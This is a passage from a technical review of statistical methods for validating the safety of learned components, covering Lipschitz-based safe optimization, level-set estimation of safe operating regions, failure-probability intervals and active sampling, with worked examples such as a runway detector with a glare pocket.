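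*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) varies one measured factor at a time in the driving simulator CARLA. One test varies the width of a gap between two parked cars. A rule-based driving program failed to pass cleanly in all three runs at each width up to 3.02 metres, and succeeded in all three at each width from 3.26 metres. The learned driver TFv6 changed more gradually, with mixed results at some widths. Three runs per width are too few to measure how steeply the success rate changes, because three passes out of three are compatible with any success rate above 0.37.

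Two other tests show failures that the depth of intrusion into the lane would not predict. When a vending machine and two waste bins stood beside the road, TFv6 failed to proceed in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing intruded into its lane. It passed cleanly in every run only at the deepest intrusion. In another test, the researchers placed fourteen objects the same distance into the lane, leaving about 8 metres free. TFv6 passed twelve of them every time, but passed the vending machine and a plastic chair in only one of three runs each. A Lipschitz constant places no bound on such a difference unless the engineer defines a distance between objects such as a chair and a waste bin.

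CARLA itself is not fully deterministic. Bulat's group ran the same settings twice and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics calculations diverged. Randomness that begins only after a collision cannot smooth the probability of that collision.

Success can also be patchy across goals. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) maps where a trained policy goes when given different goals. For one goal, the success rate was zero because the policy led to several other end points instead. The paper also found that geometric closeness alone did not determine success.

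Unsafe regions can be extremely small. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) estimates the starting states from which a controller reaches its target without leaving a permitted region. In each of three test cases, between 135,702 and 815,296 random states fell inside the estimate, and exactly one of them was unsafe. More precise simulation confirmed that all three were unsafe. If one state in 815,296 is unsafe, an engineer needs about 2.4 million random trials for a 95 per cent chance of finding an unsafe one. A single unsafe state is not enough to determine whether it belongs to an isolated pocket or a thin strip along the boundary.

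### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose a version of SafeOpt that decides which settings are safe from a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit instead of a norm bound. Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, or LoSBO, starts from at least one setting known to be safe and assumes that the measurement noise never exceeds $E$. After measuring a performance of $y_i$ at setting $x_i$, it adds a new setting $x$ to the safe set if

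$$y_i-E-L\,d(x_i,x)\ge h,$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold. The true performance at $x_i$ is at least $y_i-E$, and it can fall by at most $L\,d(x_i,x)$ on the way to $x$. If both limits are correct, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting.

The search still uses a Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but not to decide what is safe. A wrong kernel or multiplier can therefore slow the search but not make it unsafe. The rule also works with noise limits that vary between settings, and with other known limits on how fast the function changes.

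In the experiments where SafeOpt with the true norm often failed to start, LoSBO failed to start in only 0.018 per cent of runs. It made no unsafe trials, and its final performance averaged 91 per cent of the best possible, slightly higher than any version of SafeOpt. But Fiedler's group took the slope limit from the true function, so the results measure how well the method works when the engineer has the right limit.

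If the assumed Lipschitz constant is too small, the safety guarantee no longer holds. Suppose an engineer measures an altitude margin of 10 feet at one roll angle, with noise of at most 2 feet, and assumes a slope of at most 2 feet per degree. With a safety threshold of zero, the rule classifies every angle within 4 degrees of the measured one as safe. If the true slope can reach 4 feet per degree, the margin at the edge of that range could be as low as −8 feet.

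The rule, like the bounds of Lahr and colleagues, assumes bounded noise and is useless for single pass/fail trials. For these it needs $E=1$, so even a pass gives a lower limit of zero. The engineer must first combine many runs at one condition into a confidence limit, which again requires the 874 trials per centre from the covering calculation.

### Pooling nearby pass/fail trials

Sharing results between neighbouring conditions avoids some of that repetition. Rolland, Kavis and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient learning of smooth probability functions from Bernoulli tests with guarantees*, assume that $p$ is Lipschitz on a domain rescaled to the unit cube and that the $t$ trial conditions are independent and uniformly distributed. To estimate $p(x)$, their method counts the passes and failures within a distance $\rho$ of $x$ and treats them as if they had all happened at $x$. With a uniform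 prior, the result is a beta distribution, the standard posterior for a success rate:

$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+\text{passes},\;1+\text{failures}).$$

The radius must shrink as trials accumulate, in proportion to $t^{-1/(d+2)}$. An earlier method with a fixed rule for sharing results stopped improving, because it kept averaging over conditions with different success rates. With a suitably chosen radius, Rolland's group prove that the expected squared error is at most of order

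$$L^{2d/(d+2)}\,t^{-2/(d+2)}$$

at every condition, averaged over where the trials fall and how they turn out.

The theorem's rate comes from balancing bias against variance. Averaging over a radius $\rho$ can cause a bias of up to $L\rho$. About $t\rho^d$ trials fall within the radius, so the variance is of order $1/(t\rho^d)$. Setting the squared bias equal to the variance gives $\rho=(L^2t)^{-1/(d+2)}$, and substituting this into $L^2\rho^2$ gives the rate.

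With two circumstances, $L=1$ and 10,000 trials, this radius is 0.1 and each estimate uses about 314 trials. With $L=32$, the radius shrinks to 0.018 and each estimate uses only about ten trials, so it is very rough. Shrinking the radius as $t$ grows gives the right rate in $t$ even without $L$, but the engineer needs $L$ to choose a good radius for a given number of trials.

She also needs $L$ to interpret the uncertainty, because the beta distribution accounts for the random outcomes but not for the bias from averaging over nearby points. Suppose she uses the radius of 0.1, but a round pocket of radius 0.025 is centered at $x$, with a success rate of 0.19 inside and 0.99 outside. The pocket covers a sixteenth of the area she averages over, so the expected pass rate is 0.94. With 314 trials, the credible interval typically runs from about 0.91 to 0.96, far above the true value of 0.19. Widening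 the interval by 0.1 on each side would allow for the bias if $L=1$ were correct, but here it lowers the bottom of the interval only to about 0.81.

The method is fast, since the time for each estimate grows only linearly with the number of trials. But it still has difficulty when there are many circumstances, and so many dimensions. In Rolland's experiments, a Gaussian process with a logistic link depended on dimension in the same way.

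### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

One objection to all these methods is that engineers rarely know $L$ either. Fiedler and colleagues reply that $L$ can come from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and that practitioners must judge it case by case. Physics may limit how fast performance can change in a control setting, but an image network seldom has such a limit unless known random variation blurs the operating condition.

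Estimates of $L$ from the trials tend to be too low. The slope between two exact function values cannot exceed the true constant, so the largest slope observed is a lower bound on $L$. In the glare example, the success rates at 3 and 4 degrees are equal, so the slope between them is zero, while the true constant is at least 5.3 per degree. Even with exact success rates at 20 random glide slopes, there is a 36 per cent chance that none lies in the pocket and the estimate is still zero.

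Noise pushes the raw estimate the other way. Two runs at almost the same condition, one a pass and one a failure, give an enormous slope whatever the true function is. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) therefore subtracts the most that noise could contribute. If the conditions are known exactly, its estimate is

$$\hat L=\max\left\{0,\;\max_{j\ne k}\frac{|y_j-y_k|-2E}{d(x_j,x_k)}\right\}.$$

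With single pass/fail results and $E=1$, the numerator is never positive, so the estimate is always zero.

The guarantee for this estimator allows a small share $\epsilon$ of cases to be steeper than the estimate. It requires at least $\frac1\epsilon\ln\frac1\delta$ samples for confidence $1-\delta$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 2,996 samples, almost the same as the number of trials needed to find a pocket containing that share of cases. A rarer pocket can have any slope without violating the guarantee.

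Finding the steepest place also gets harder as circumstances are added. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) studies the worst case, in which the function reaches its greatest slope at a single point. The probability of missing the Lipschitz constant by more than a tolerance $\delta$ is then at most $3\exp(-n\kappa\delta^{2d-1})$, where $n$ is the number of trials and $\kappa$ depends on the number of circumstances $d$. Under this bound, halving the tolerance at the same confidence requires 8 times as many trials with two circumstances and 128 times as many with four.

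Rounding up can eventually correct the shortfall. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, take the largest observed slope and round it up to the next value on a preset list, such as the powers of two. For any one non-constant function, enough random trials make it likely that the rounded value is large enough. But the number of trials required depends on the function, and a narrower pocket requires more.

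Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that no one can estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every condition. The data can provide a lower confidence bound, which is the smallest Lipschitz constant $L$ of any function that fits the repeated measurements closely enough. Keslin proves that this bound approaches the true constant as the number of tested conditions grows, provided the conditions are drawn independently and the noise is Gaussian.

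Keslin suggests lowering the confidence level so that the bound overestimates the Lipschitz constant more often. But if the true constant exceeds the bound with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the bound overestimates it with probability at most $\alpha$. Lowering the confidence level raises $\alpha$, which allows more overestimates but doesn't guarantee any. An engineer who uses such an estimate for safety still has to use knowledge of the component to justify why nothing steeper lies between the tested conditions.

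## Errors in the estimated safe region

To decide where to allow the component, an engineer sets a threshold $h$, such as 0.95, and estimates the level set, which is the set of operating conditions $x$ where the true success rate $p(x)$ is at least $h$. This estimate is called the estimated safe region. The dangerous errors are the conditions in this region where $p(x)<h$, which make up the false-safe region.

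An error in the estimate of $p(x)$ changes whether a condition is classified as safe only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, for example, an estimate of 0.99 for a true value of 0.96 leaves the classification correct, but an estimate of 0.96 for a true value of 0.94 creates a false-safe condition.

### Three measures of error

The worst shortfall is the largest value of $\max(0,h-p(x))$ among the conditions in the estimated safe region. A second measure is the size of the false-safe region, either as a share of the domain or as the probability that a condition met in use falls inside it. The third is the distance between the true level set $G$ and the estimate $\hat G$, usually the Hausdorff distance:

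$$\max\Big\{\sup_{x\in\hat G}d(x,G),\ \sup_{x\in G}d(x,\hat G)\Big\}.$$

Here $d(x,G)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $G$, so the Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the other set.

Suppose the runway detector succeeds 99 per cent of the time at glide slopes from 1 to 4 degrees, except in the glare pocket between 3.35 and 3.65 degrees, where it succeeds 19 per cent of the time. Above 4 degrees, its success rate falls by 2 percentage points per degree, reaching the 95 per cent threshold at 6 degrees and 93 per cent at 7. The table compares three maps, each with one error.

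| | Misses the pocket | Sets the upper limit at 7 degrees | Adds a strip from 6.97 to 7 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst shortfall | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| False-safe share of the domain | 5% | 17% | 0.5% |
| Hausdorff distance (degrees) | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |

The map that misses the pocket has the smallest Hausdorff distance and by far the largest shortfall. The map with the extra strip has a very small false-safe region, but part of it lies one degree from the nearest safe condition. Singh, Scott and Nowak (2009), in *Adaptive Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, warn of this second pattern. A volume-based measure averages error over the whole domain, so an estimate can score well and still be far from the true set in places.

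The ranking of the three maps also depends on how the component is used. If aircraft fly only glide slopes between 3 and 4 degrees, and fly each equally often, the map that misses the pocket is wrong for 30 per cent of approaches and the other two are never wrong.

### Inner, outer and undecided sets

An error band gives an inner and an outer estimate of the safe region. If the band at each condition $x$ runs from $l(x)$ to $u(x)$, the inner set contains the conditions where $l(x)\ge h$, and the outer set contains those where $u(x)\ge h$. Conditions in the outer set but not the inner one are undecided.

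If the band contains the whole success-rate function, then $p(x)\ge l(x)\ge h$ everywhere in the inner set, so the inner set has no false-safe conditions. Any condition with $p(x)\ge h$ also has $u(x)\ge h$, so the outer set includes every safe condition. With a 95 per cent band, both statements hold with at least 95 per cent probability. For a norm-based band, this probability is taken over the noise in the trials, with the component fixed.

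*Inverse set estimation and inversion of simultaneous confidence intervals* (Ren, Telschow and Schwartzman, 2022) proves that the probability that the inner and outer sets are correct for all thresholds $h$ at once equals the coverage of the band. An engineer who finds the inner set for a threshold of 0.95 too small can therefore look at the one for 0.90 without weakening the guarantee. For any single threshold, the guarantee is conservative. An earlier method worked only for one preset threshold and in the limit of many samples. It did not achieve its stated coverage in simulations with 29 samples per location, the same number as in the climate data that Ren and colleagues studied.

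A separate interval at each condition does not give this protection. Suppose the success rate is just below the threshold at 400 conditions, and the engineer calculates a 95 per cent lower limit at each. Up to 5 per cent of these limits will lie above the true rate, so she can expect to declare as many as 20 unsafe conditions safe.

A band can leave a large set of conditions undecided. The 1,000 trials at 4 degrees in the earlier worked example gave a half-width of 0.076 with $B=1$. Even if the estimate there is 0.99, the lower edge of the band is 0.914, which is enough for a threshold of 0.90 but leaves the condition undecided for 0.95.

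### Finding a safe region without a band

A band gives more information than the decision requires, since the engineer only needs to know which side of $h$ each condition is on. A method that estimates the safe region directly still needs a limit on how steeply $p(x)$ can change. *Optimal subgroup selection* (Reeve, Cannings and Samworth, 2021) studies how to choose a group of patients for whom a treatment works well enough. The method must ensure that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the data, the chosen region contains no point below the threshold.

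Reeve and colleagues prove that if the engineer knows only that $p$ has some finite Lipschitz constant, and not how large it is, any method that keeps the guarantee for all such functions must choose a region of zero probability at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. With $\alpha=0.05$, this happens in at least 95 per cent of experiments, even for a component that always passes. If her best guess at $p$ happened to be right, the engineer could do as well by ignoring the trials and declaring the whole safe region implied by that guess 5 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise.

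A tester who knows the constant $L$ can test small boxes. If a box of width $w$ contains an unsafe condition, the success rate is at most $h+Lw$ everywhere in the box. If all $N$ trials in the box pass, the p-value for the hypothesis that it contains an unsafe condition is therefore $(h+Lw)^N$. Reeve and colleagues use a more general formula that allows for failures, and they apply Holm's procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses together.

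If one circumstance is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and split into 50 intervals of width 0.02, then with $L=1$ the p-value after $N$ passes and no failures is $0.97^N$. The first interval to qualify needs a p-value of at most $0.05/50$, which takes 227 passes without a failure. These trials can be anywhere in the interval, so the engineer doesn't have to repeat exact conditions. With $L=32$, the intervals must be narrower than 0.0016, because otherwise $h+Lw$ is at least 1 and no number of passes is enough.

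### Choosing trials near the threshold

If the goal is to classify conditions, trials are wasted where the success rate is clearly above or below the threshold. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, use a Gaussian process to direct trials to the doubtful conditions. Their algorithm works on a finite list of conditions and allows an error of up to $\xi$:

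1. It calculates an interval from $l(x)$ to $u(x)$ at each condition and intersects it with the earlier intervals there, so that intervals never widen.
2. It declares a condition safe if $l(x)+\xi>h$ and unsafe if $u(x)-\xi\le h$. These decisions are final.
3. Among the remaining conditions, it runs the next trial where the ambiguity, $\min\{u(x)-h,\ h-l(x)\}$, is largest.
4. It stops when no unclassified conditions remain.

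For a threshold of $h=0.95$, an interval from 0.90 to 0.99 has an ambiguity of 0.04 and one from 0.93 to 0.98 has an ambiguity of 0.02, so the algorithm tests the first condition. With $\xi=0.03$, it would declare the second condition safe, even though its success rate could be as low as 0.93. The estimated safe region is therefore larger than the inner set and can contain false-safe conditions, but their success rates are at most $\xi$ below the threshold if the intervals are correct. An engineer who wants no false-safe conditions can raise the algorithm's threshold to $h+\xi$.

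The algorithm's theorem limits both the number of trials and the error. It stops after at most $N$ trials, where $N$ is the smallest number for which

$$\frac{N}{\beta_N\gamma_N}\ge\frac{C}{\xi^2},\qquad C=\frac{8}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)}.$$

The worst error is then at most $\xi$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\lambda$ is the model's noise variance, and $\gamma_N$ is the maximum information gain. In this literature, $\beta_N$ is the square of the multiplier used for the error bands above, so an interval's half-width is $\sqrt{\beta_N}$ posterior standard deviations.

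The proof first bounds each condition's ambiguity by half the width of its interval. The information gain limits the sum of the posterior variances at the conditions the algorithm tests, so their average is at most a constant times $\gamma_N/N$. The largest ambiguity never increases, so after $N$ trials its square is at most a constant times $\beta_N\gamma_N/N$. Once this bound is small enough compared with $\xi^2$, the algorithm has classified every condition.

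Gotovos and colleagues assume that the function is a random draw from a known Gaussian process. Their probability is therefore taken over functions drawn from that prior as well as over noise, and it can be wrong for a particular component. Seno, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation*, prove a version for pass/fail results from one fixed function, with the probability taken over the noise alone. They look for the doses of a cancer drug at which the probability of unacceptable side effects stays below a target such as 30 per cent.

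The theorem treats the function as fixed and assumes a bound $B$ on its RKHS norm, rather than assuming that the function is a random draw. The theorem depends on everything the error band depends on, including the kernel, the norm bound and the noise assumption. If the band misses a failure pocket, the algorithm can declare the pocket safe and stop with a shortfall far greater than $\xi$.

### What the information gain measures

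The information gain from a set of trials is how much their results reduce the surrogate's uncertainty about the function, measured by entropy. The maximum information gain $\gamma_N$ is the largest gain possible with $N$ trials. It is small if the kernel strongly correlates the function's values across conditions.

With prior variance 1, $N$ trials at a single condition have an information gain of $\tfrac12\ln(1+N/\lambda)$. For $\lambda=0.25$, the gain is 4.1 after 1,000 trials and 7.6 after a million. With seven conditions that are uncorrelated under the kernel, the maximum gain from a total of 1,000 trials is 22.

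The seven conditions also show how loose the theorem is. With $\xi=0.02$, $\delta=0.05$ and $B=1.3$, the formula in Seno and colleagues guarantees that the algorithm stops within about 130 million trials. This value of $B$ allows for success rates of up to 0.99 at all seven conditions after subtracting one half from every result. Under its own stopping rule, the algorithm stops after at most about 530,000 trials, since every half-width is below 0.02 by then. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same accuracy at all seven with about 49,000 trials in total. The algorithm would compare better with a kernel that shares information between conditions, but these conditions have no information to share.

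The kernel also determines how quickly the required number of trials grows as $\xi$ shrinks. With $d$ circumstances, $\gamma_N$ grows as $(\ln N)^{d+1}$ for the Gaussian kernel and roughly as $N^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ for Matérn kernels. In the fixed-function version, $\beta_N$ contains $\gamma_N$, so the denominator $\beta_N\gamma_N$ grows as $\gamma_N^2$.

With two circumstances and $\nu=3/2$, halving $\xi$ then multiplies the guaranteed number of trials by about 1,000, compared with about 10 in the random-draw version. With $\nu=1/2$, the denominator grows faster than $N$, so the fixed-function theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm stops. Rougher kernels, which are safer for coverage, therefore have weaker stopping guarantees.

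Gotovos and colleagues call their bound fairly conservative, and in their experiments they set the multiplier to 3, which is smaller than the theorem requires. They tested the algorithm on delays to internet servers around the world and on algae in Lake Zurich. It performed about as well as straddle, an older rule that uses nearly the same measure of ambiguity. Both did clearly better than choosing the condition with the largest posterior variance.

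The F1 score used to evaluate the results is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the estimated region that is truly in the level set) and recall (the share of the level set that the estimate includes). It measures overlap in volume, while the theorem concerns the worst error. In the glide-slope example, the map that misses the pocket has an F1 score of 0.97, and the map with the wrong upper limit has 0.90. An engineer who chose by F1 score would therefore pick the first map, although its shortfall is 0.76 and the second map's is 0.02.

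### How much of the domain is near the threshold

A small error in $p(x)$ can put a large region on the wrong side of the threshold if the success rate is nearly flat there. Suppose a map is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ at every condition. It can then misclassify only conditions where $p(x)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $h$. A margin condition limits how many of these there are:

$$\text{share of the domain with }|p(x)-h|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ is at most }\ A\,\varepsilon^q.$$

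The false-safe share is therefore also at most $A\varepsilon^q$. A larger exponent $q$ means that fewer conditions lie close to the threshold.

In the example, the success rate falls by 0.02 per degree as it crosses 0.95. If the map's error is at most 0.01, the false-safe strip beyond 6 degrees can be up to half a degree wide, or 8 per cent of the domain. If the success rate fell ten times as fast, the strip would cover at most 0.8 per cent. If the success rate were 0.945 everywhere from 4 to 7 degrees, half the domain could be false-safe. In all three cases, the success rate in the false-safe region is at most 0.01 below 0.95.

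Smoothness limits how large $q$ can be. If $p$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, every condition within a distance $\varepsilon/L$ of the boundary has a success rate within $\varepsilon$ of $h$. The share of such conditions normally shrinks no faster than in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so $q$ is at most 1. If the success rate drops abruptly at the edge of a failure pocket, no conditions there have success rates near the threshold, which is the best case for the margin condition. But the argument requires the map to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere, which fails if no trial lands in the pocket.

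Reeve and colleagues show how a similar condition limits any method that keeps their guarantee against false-safe conditions. They measure how much of the best safe region of an allowed shape, such as a box, the method leaves out. For a success rate with a known Lipschitz constant and trials spread evenly over the domain, the smallest achievable loss in the worst case is close to

$$n^{-q/(2+d)},$$

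apart from logarithmic factors. With two circumstances, halving the loss takes 16 times as many trials if $q=1$ and 256 times as many if $q=1/2$.

Similar limits are known for estimating the level sets of probability densities, which describe where random observations tend to fall. This problem has the same structure as the one for success rates. *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* weights each misclassified point by how far its density is from the threshold. For a Lipschitz density, no method can reduce this weighted error faster than $n^{-(1+q)/(2+d)}$ in the worst case. The weighting adds the 1 in the numerator of the exponent, because if the estimate is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, misclassified points fill a share of about $\varepsilon^q$ and each has a weight of at most $\varepsilon$.

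For the Hausdorff distance, Singh and colleagues assume that the density differs from the threshold by at least a constant times the $a$-th power of the distance from the boundary. The best possible rate is then

$$\left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right)^{-1/(d+2a)}.$$

In two dimensions, halving the distance takes about 16 times as many observations if the density crosses the threshold at a steady slope ($a=1$), and about 64 times as many if it flattens out there like a parabola ($a=2$). Their method reaches nearly this rate without knowing $a$. But the theorem excludes level sets with arbitrarily thin ribbons or arbitrarily small isolated pieces, because no finite sample can reveal them. In all three results, the function or density is fixed and the data are random.

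### Guarantees that hold only under the posterior

The algorithm of Gotovos's group can keep testing a condition whose success rate is almost exactly at the threshold. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, add a third class for values within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold. For each condition on a finite list, the surrogate's posterior gives the probability that the value is above the threshold, below it or in this narrow range. The algorithm chooses the most probable of the three classes, and the probability that the choice is wrong is

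$$r(x)=\min\{\Pr(\text{above}),\ \Pr(\text{below}),\ \Pr(\text{not near})\}.$$

The probability of at least one mistake on the list is at most the sum of the $r(x)$, and the algorithm stops once this sum is no more than $1-\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the confidence level, unlike in the theorem above, and Ishibashi and colleagues set it to 0.99. With 400 conditions, the average $r(x)$ must then be at most 0.000025.

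This 99 per cent is calculated over functions drawn from the surrogate's posterior, not over repeated trials of one component. If the kernel makes the posterior too narrow, the sum becomes small too early and the algorithm stops while the map still contains errors.

The tests used three standard mathematical functions, each on a grid of 400 conditions with noise, and measurements of impurities in two silicon ingots. A rule that stopped only when every condition had a clear classification often did not stop within the budget. The new rule stopped once the F-score had levelled off. The F-score does not measure how often the whole list was classified correctly, so these results do not test the 99 per cent figure.

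A competing stopping rule in the same experiments gives some evidence of overconfidence. It draws functions from the posterior and stops when at least 95 per cent of them imply an F-score above 0.95. On two of the three mathematical functions, the actual F-score when it stopped tended to be below 0.95. The new rule relies on the same kind of posterior, with a Gaussian kernel and parameters refitted after each trial.

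Some practical rules use a threshold much lower than 99 per cent. The dose-finding design that Seno and colleagues propose for actual use classifies a dose as safe if the posterior probability that its toxicity is within the limit is at least one half. Their theorem does not apply directly to this design because it models a latent function with a logistic link. In their worked example with 36 patients, the probabilities for the five doses were 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.68 and 0.16. The design recommended the fourth dose, although the surrogate gave it a 32 per cent chance of exceeding the toxicity limit.

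### An interval for the overall failure probability

*Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* (Sorokin and Rao, 2023) uses misclassification probabilities to bound the overall probability $P$ that a run fails under the conditions met in use. The method assumes a deterministic simulation that returns a margin. A Gaussian process fitted to the margins gives a posterior probability $b(x)$ that a run under condition $x$ fails. The estimated failure region contains the conditions where $b(x)\ge\frac12$, and the estimate $\hat P$ is the probability of encountering one of them.

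The derivation has three steps:

1. $P$ and $\hat P$ can differ only because of misclassified conditions, so $|P-\hat P|\le M$, where $M$ is the probability of encountering a misclassified condition.
2. Each condition is misclassified with posterior probability $\min\{b(x),1-b(x)\}$. The posterior mean of $M$ is the average of this quantity over the conditions met in use, which we can write as $e$.
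3. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity exceeds $1/\alpha$ times its mean with probability at most $\alpha$. So $M$ is at most $e/\alpha$ with posterior probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The credible interval is therefore

$$\hat P\pm\frac{e}{\alpha}.$$

The same argument bounds the false-safe region, since every false-safe condition is misclassified. If the average misclassification probability is 0.002, the probability of encountering a false-safe condition is at most 0.04 with 95 per cent posterior probability.

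Calculating $e$ requires many evaluations of the surrogate but no further simulation runs. Sorokin and Rao choose new trials by drawing conditions at random with a density proportional to $\min\{b(x),1-b(x)\}$, which favours conditions whose classification is most doubtful. The draws are independent, so several simulations can run in parallel.

The method's interval for the failure probability contained the true value on all five benchmark functions tested, and it narrowed as trials accumulated. The functions had between one and six inputs and true failure probabilities from 0.50 down to 0.0074. The actual error was usually at most a tenth of what the interval indicated. The method was also used to estimate the probability of a wave higher than 3 metres in a tsunami simulation, but the true probability is unknown.

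The intervals are wide because Markov's inequality uses only the mean of $M$. For the benchmark with a failure probability of 0.0074, $e$ must be below 0.00037 for the interval's half-width to be smaller than the failure probability. Even so, the wide intervals give little protection against a wrong model. Suppose the detector always fails in a region that covers 5 per cent of the domain, no trial lands there, and the surrogate gives every condition a failure probability of 0.0001. Then $\hat P=0$ and the half-width is $0.0001/0.05=0.002$, so the interval ends at 0.002, although the true failure probability is 0.05.

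As with the stopping rule, the stated 95 per cent coverage is over functions drawn from the posterior. Sorokin and Rao caution that their results depend strongly on the prior mean, the kernel and its parameters. The interval succeeded on all five functions tested, but five are too few to confirm a 95 per cent coverage rate. The interval does not yet apply to simulations with random outcomes, such as a detector whose result varies with the clouds.

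### Safe regions with many circumstances

When more than a few circumstances vary, a grid of every condition becomes too large to list. In *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026) use one global Gaussian process and a set of small boxes, called trust regions, each with its own local Gaussian process. The algorithm moves each box towards the estimated boundary of the level set and discards boxes that do not seem to contain any of it. It uses the global model to choose where to place new boxes.

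The accuracy guarantee covers only conditions outside the boxes. For any one such condition, the error relative to the threshold is, with probability at least $\Phi(\beta)$, no more than

$$\frac{\beta}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma_N}{N\ln(1+1/\lambda)}}.$$

$\beta$ is the multiplier itself, not its square. The factor $\kappa$ is at most 1 and allows for an imperfect search for the most ambiguous condition. $N$ counts the boxes the algorithm has started, not the trials inside them. The theorem assumes the function is drawn from the prior, so the probability is over functions as well as noise.

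With $\beta=1.96$, the guarantee holds at each condition with probability 97.5 per cent, so of 10,000 conditions, up to 250 on average could have larger errors. The information gain also grows quickly with the number of circumstances. For the Gaussian kernel with ten circumstances, and ignoring constants, $(\ln N)^{11}/N$ stays above 1 until $N$ reaches about $5\times10^{17}$, so the bound is useless at realistic sample sizes.

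The lack of a guarantee inside the boxes matters because the algorithm places them on the estimated boundary, where an engineer most needs to know whether a condition is safe. Ngo and colleagues argue that it matters little because the boxes occupy a tiny part of the domain, which is reasonable if the aim is to classify most of the domain correctly.

On most of eight test problems, which had 10 to 1,000 inputs and included car design, the method's F1 scores matched or exceeded those of competing methods. On the two problems with 1,000 inputs, the straddle rule found almost none of the level set. The F1 scores again measure volume, not how far the function falls below the threshold at the worst condition the method classifies as safe.

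## Checking a surrogate built by active sampling

Active sampling chooses each new trial based on the results of earlier ones, and it locates the boundary more precisely with fewer trials. However, the surrogate's errors also affect where the next trials go, so those trials may never expose the errors.

### How a wrong surrogate misdirects testing

Suppose the runway detector's first trials all miss the glare pocket around 3.5 degrees, and the surrogate puts the edge of the safe region near 6 degrees. An algorithm that tests the conditions with the most uncertain outcomes keeps testing near 6 degrees. Each result locates that edge more precisely and brings the algorithm closer to stopping, but none of the tests falls in the glare pocket. If the engineer had instead drawn 200 glide slopes at random, the chance of them all missing a pocket that fills 5 per cent of the domain would have been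 about 1 in 30,000.

A surrogate can still be wrong when active sampling stops finding anything new. Booth and Renganathan used active sampling to find the failure boundary of a two-dimensional test function with four separate failure regions. The estimated failure probability changed quickly at first but had levelled off by 100 trials, and the last 50 trials in the budget barely changed it. They warn that an estimate calculated from the surrogate's predictions inherits the surrogate's bias. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* makes a related criticism of an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, which does not guarantee exploration of the whole domain and so can miss isolated failure regions if its starting trials are not diverse enough.

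### Bayesian Safety Validation

Moss and colleagues designed their method, Bayesian Safety Validation, to balance exploration against refinement. In each round it chooses three trials, one by each of three rules, and then updates the surrogate. Write $g(x)$ for the predicted failure probability, $\sigma(x)$ for the surrogate's standard deviation and $\pi(x)$ for the density of conditions met in use. In round $t$, with a tuning constant $c$, the rules are:

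1. Exploration chooses the condition with the largest $\sigma(x)\,\pi(x)^{1/(ct)}$, which favours uncertain conditions that are common in use.
2. Boundary refinement chooses the condition with the largest $\big(g(x)(1-g(x))+0.1\,\sigma(x)\big)\,\pi(x)^{1/(ct)}$. The product $g(1-g)$ peaks where the predicted failure probability is one half.
3. Failure sampling draws a condition at random from the region where $g(x)+0.1\,\sigma(x)\ge0.5$, favouring conditions that are common in use and have a high predicted failure probability.

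The exponent $1/(ct)$ shrinks with each round, so the first two rules gradually stop favouring common conditions. The surrogate uses a Matérn kernel ($\nu=1/2$) whose preset lengthscale and prior standard deviation are both $e^{-1/10}\approx0.905$. The lengthscale is the same for every circumstance.

Boundary refinement needs the other rules because it gives low scores to narrow gaps between passing trials. Once the exponent is close to zero, a condition on the predicted boundary scores at least 0.25, while a condition with a predicted failure probability of 0.01 scores at most $0.0099+0.1\times0.905\approx0.10$, however uncertain the surrogate is there. The rule still samples large untested areas, because the prediction returns to one half far from any trial.

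Moss and colleagues measured the effect of each rule on a test problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely to be encountered in use than the other. They ran 90 trials for each combination of rules and averaged the results over five repetitions.

| Rules used | Relative error in failure probability | Share of the map classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.044 | 98.0% |
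| Boundary refinement | 0.937 | 96.0% |
| Failure sampling | 0.217 | 96.0% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 0.185 | 98.0% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 0.248 | 96.5% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 0.101 | 97.6% |
| All three | 0.036 | 97.8% |

Boundary refinement alone gave a failure probability that was off by 94 per cent of the true value, although its map was 96 per cent correct. The squares fill only about 5 per cent of the domain, so a map showing no failures would be about 95 per cent correct. Exploration alone came close to the full method on failure probability and had a slightly better map. With five repetitions, the difference between 0.044 and 0.036 may be due to chance.

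With 999 trials on the same problem, the full method's error was 0.7 per cent. Surrogates fitted to the same number of trials placed on a grid, at random or in two other evenly spread patterns had errors of 17 to 27 per cent. Active sampling can therefore be far more efficient than a fixed plan when its surrogate suits the problem.

### The runway detector

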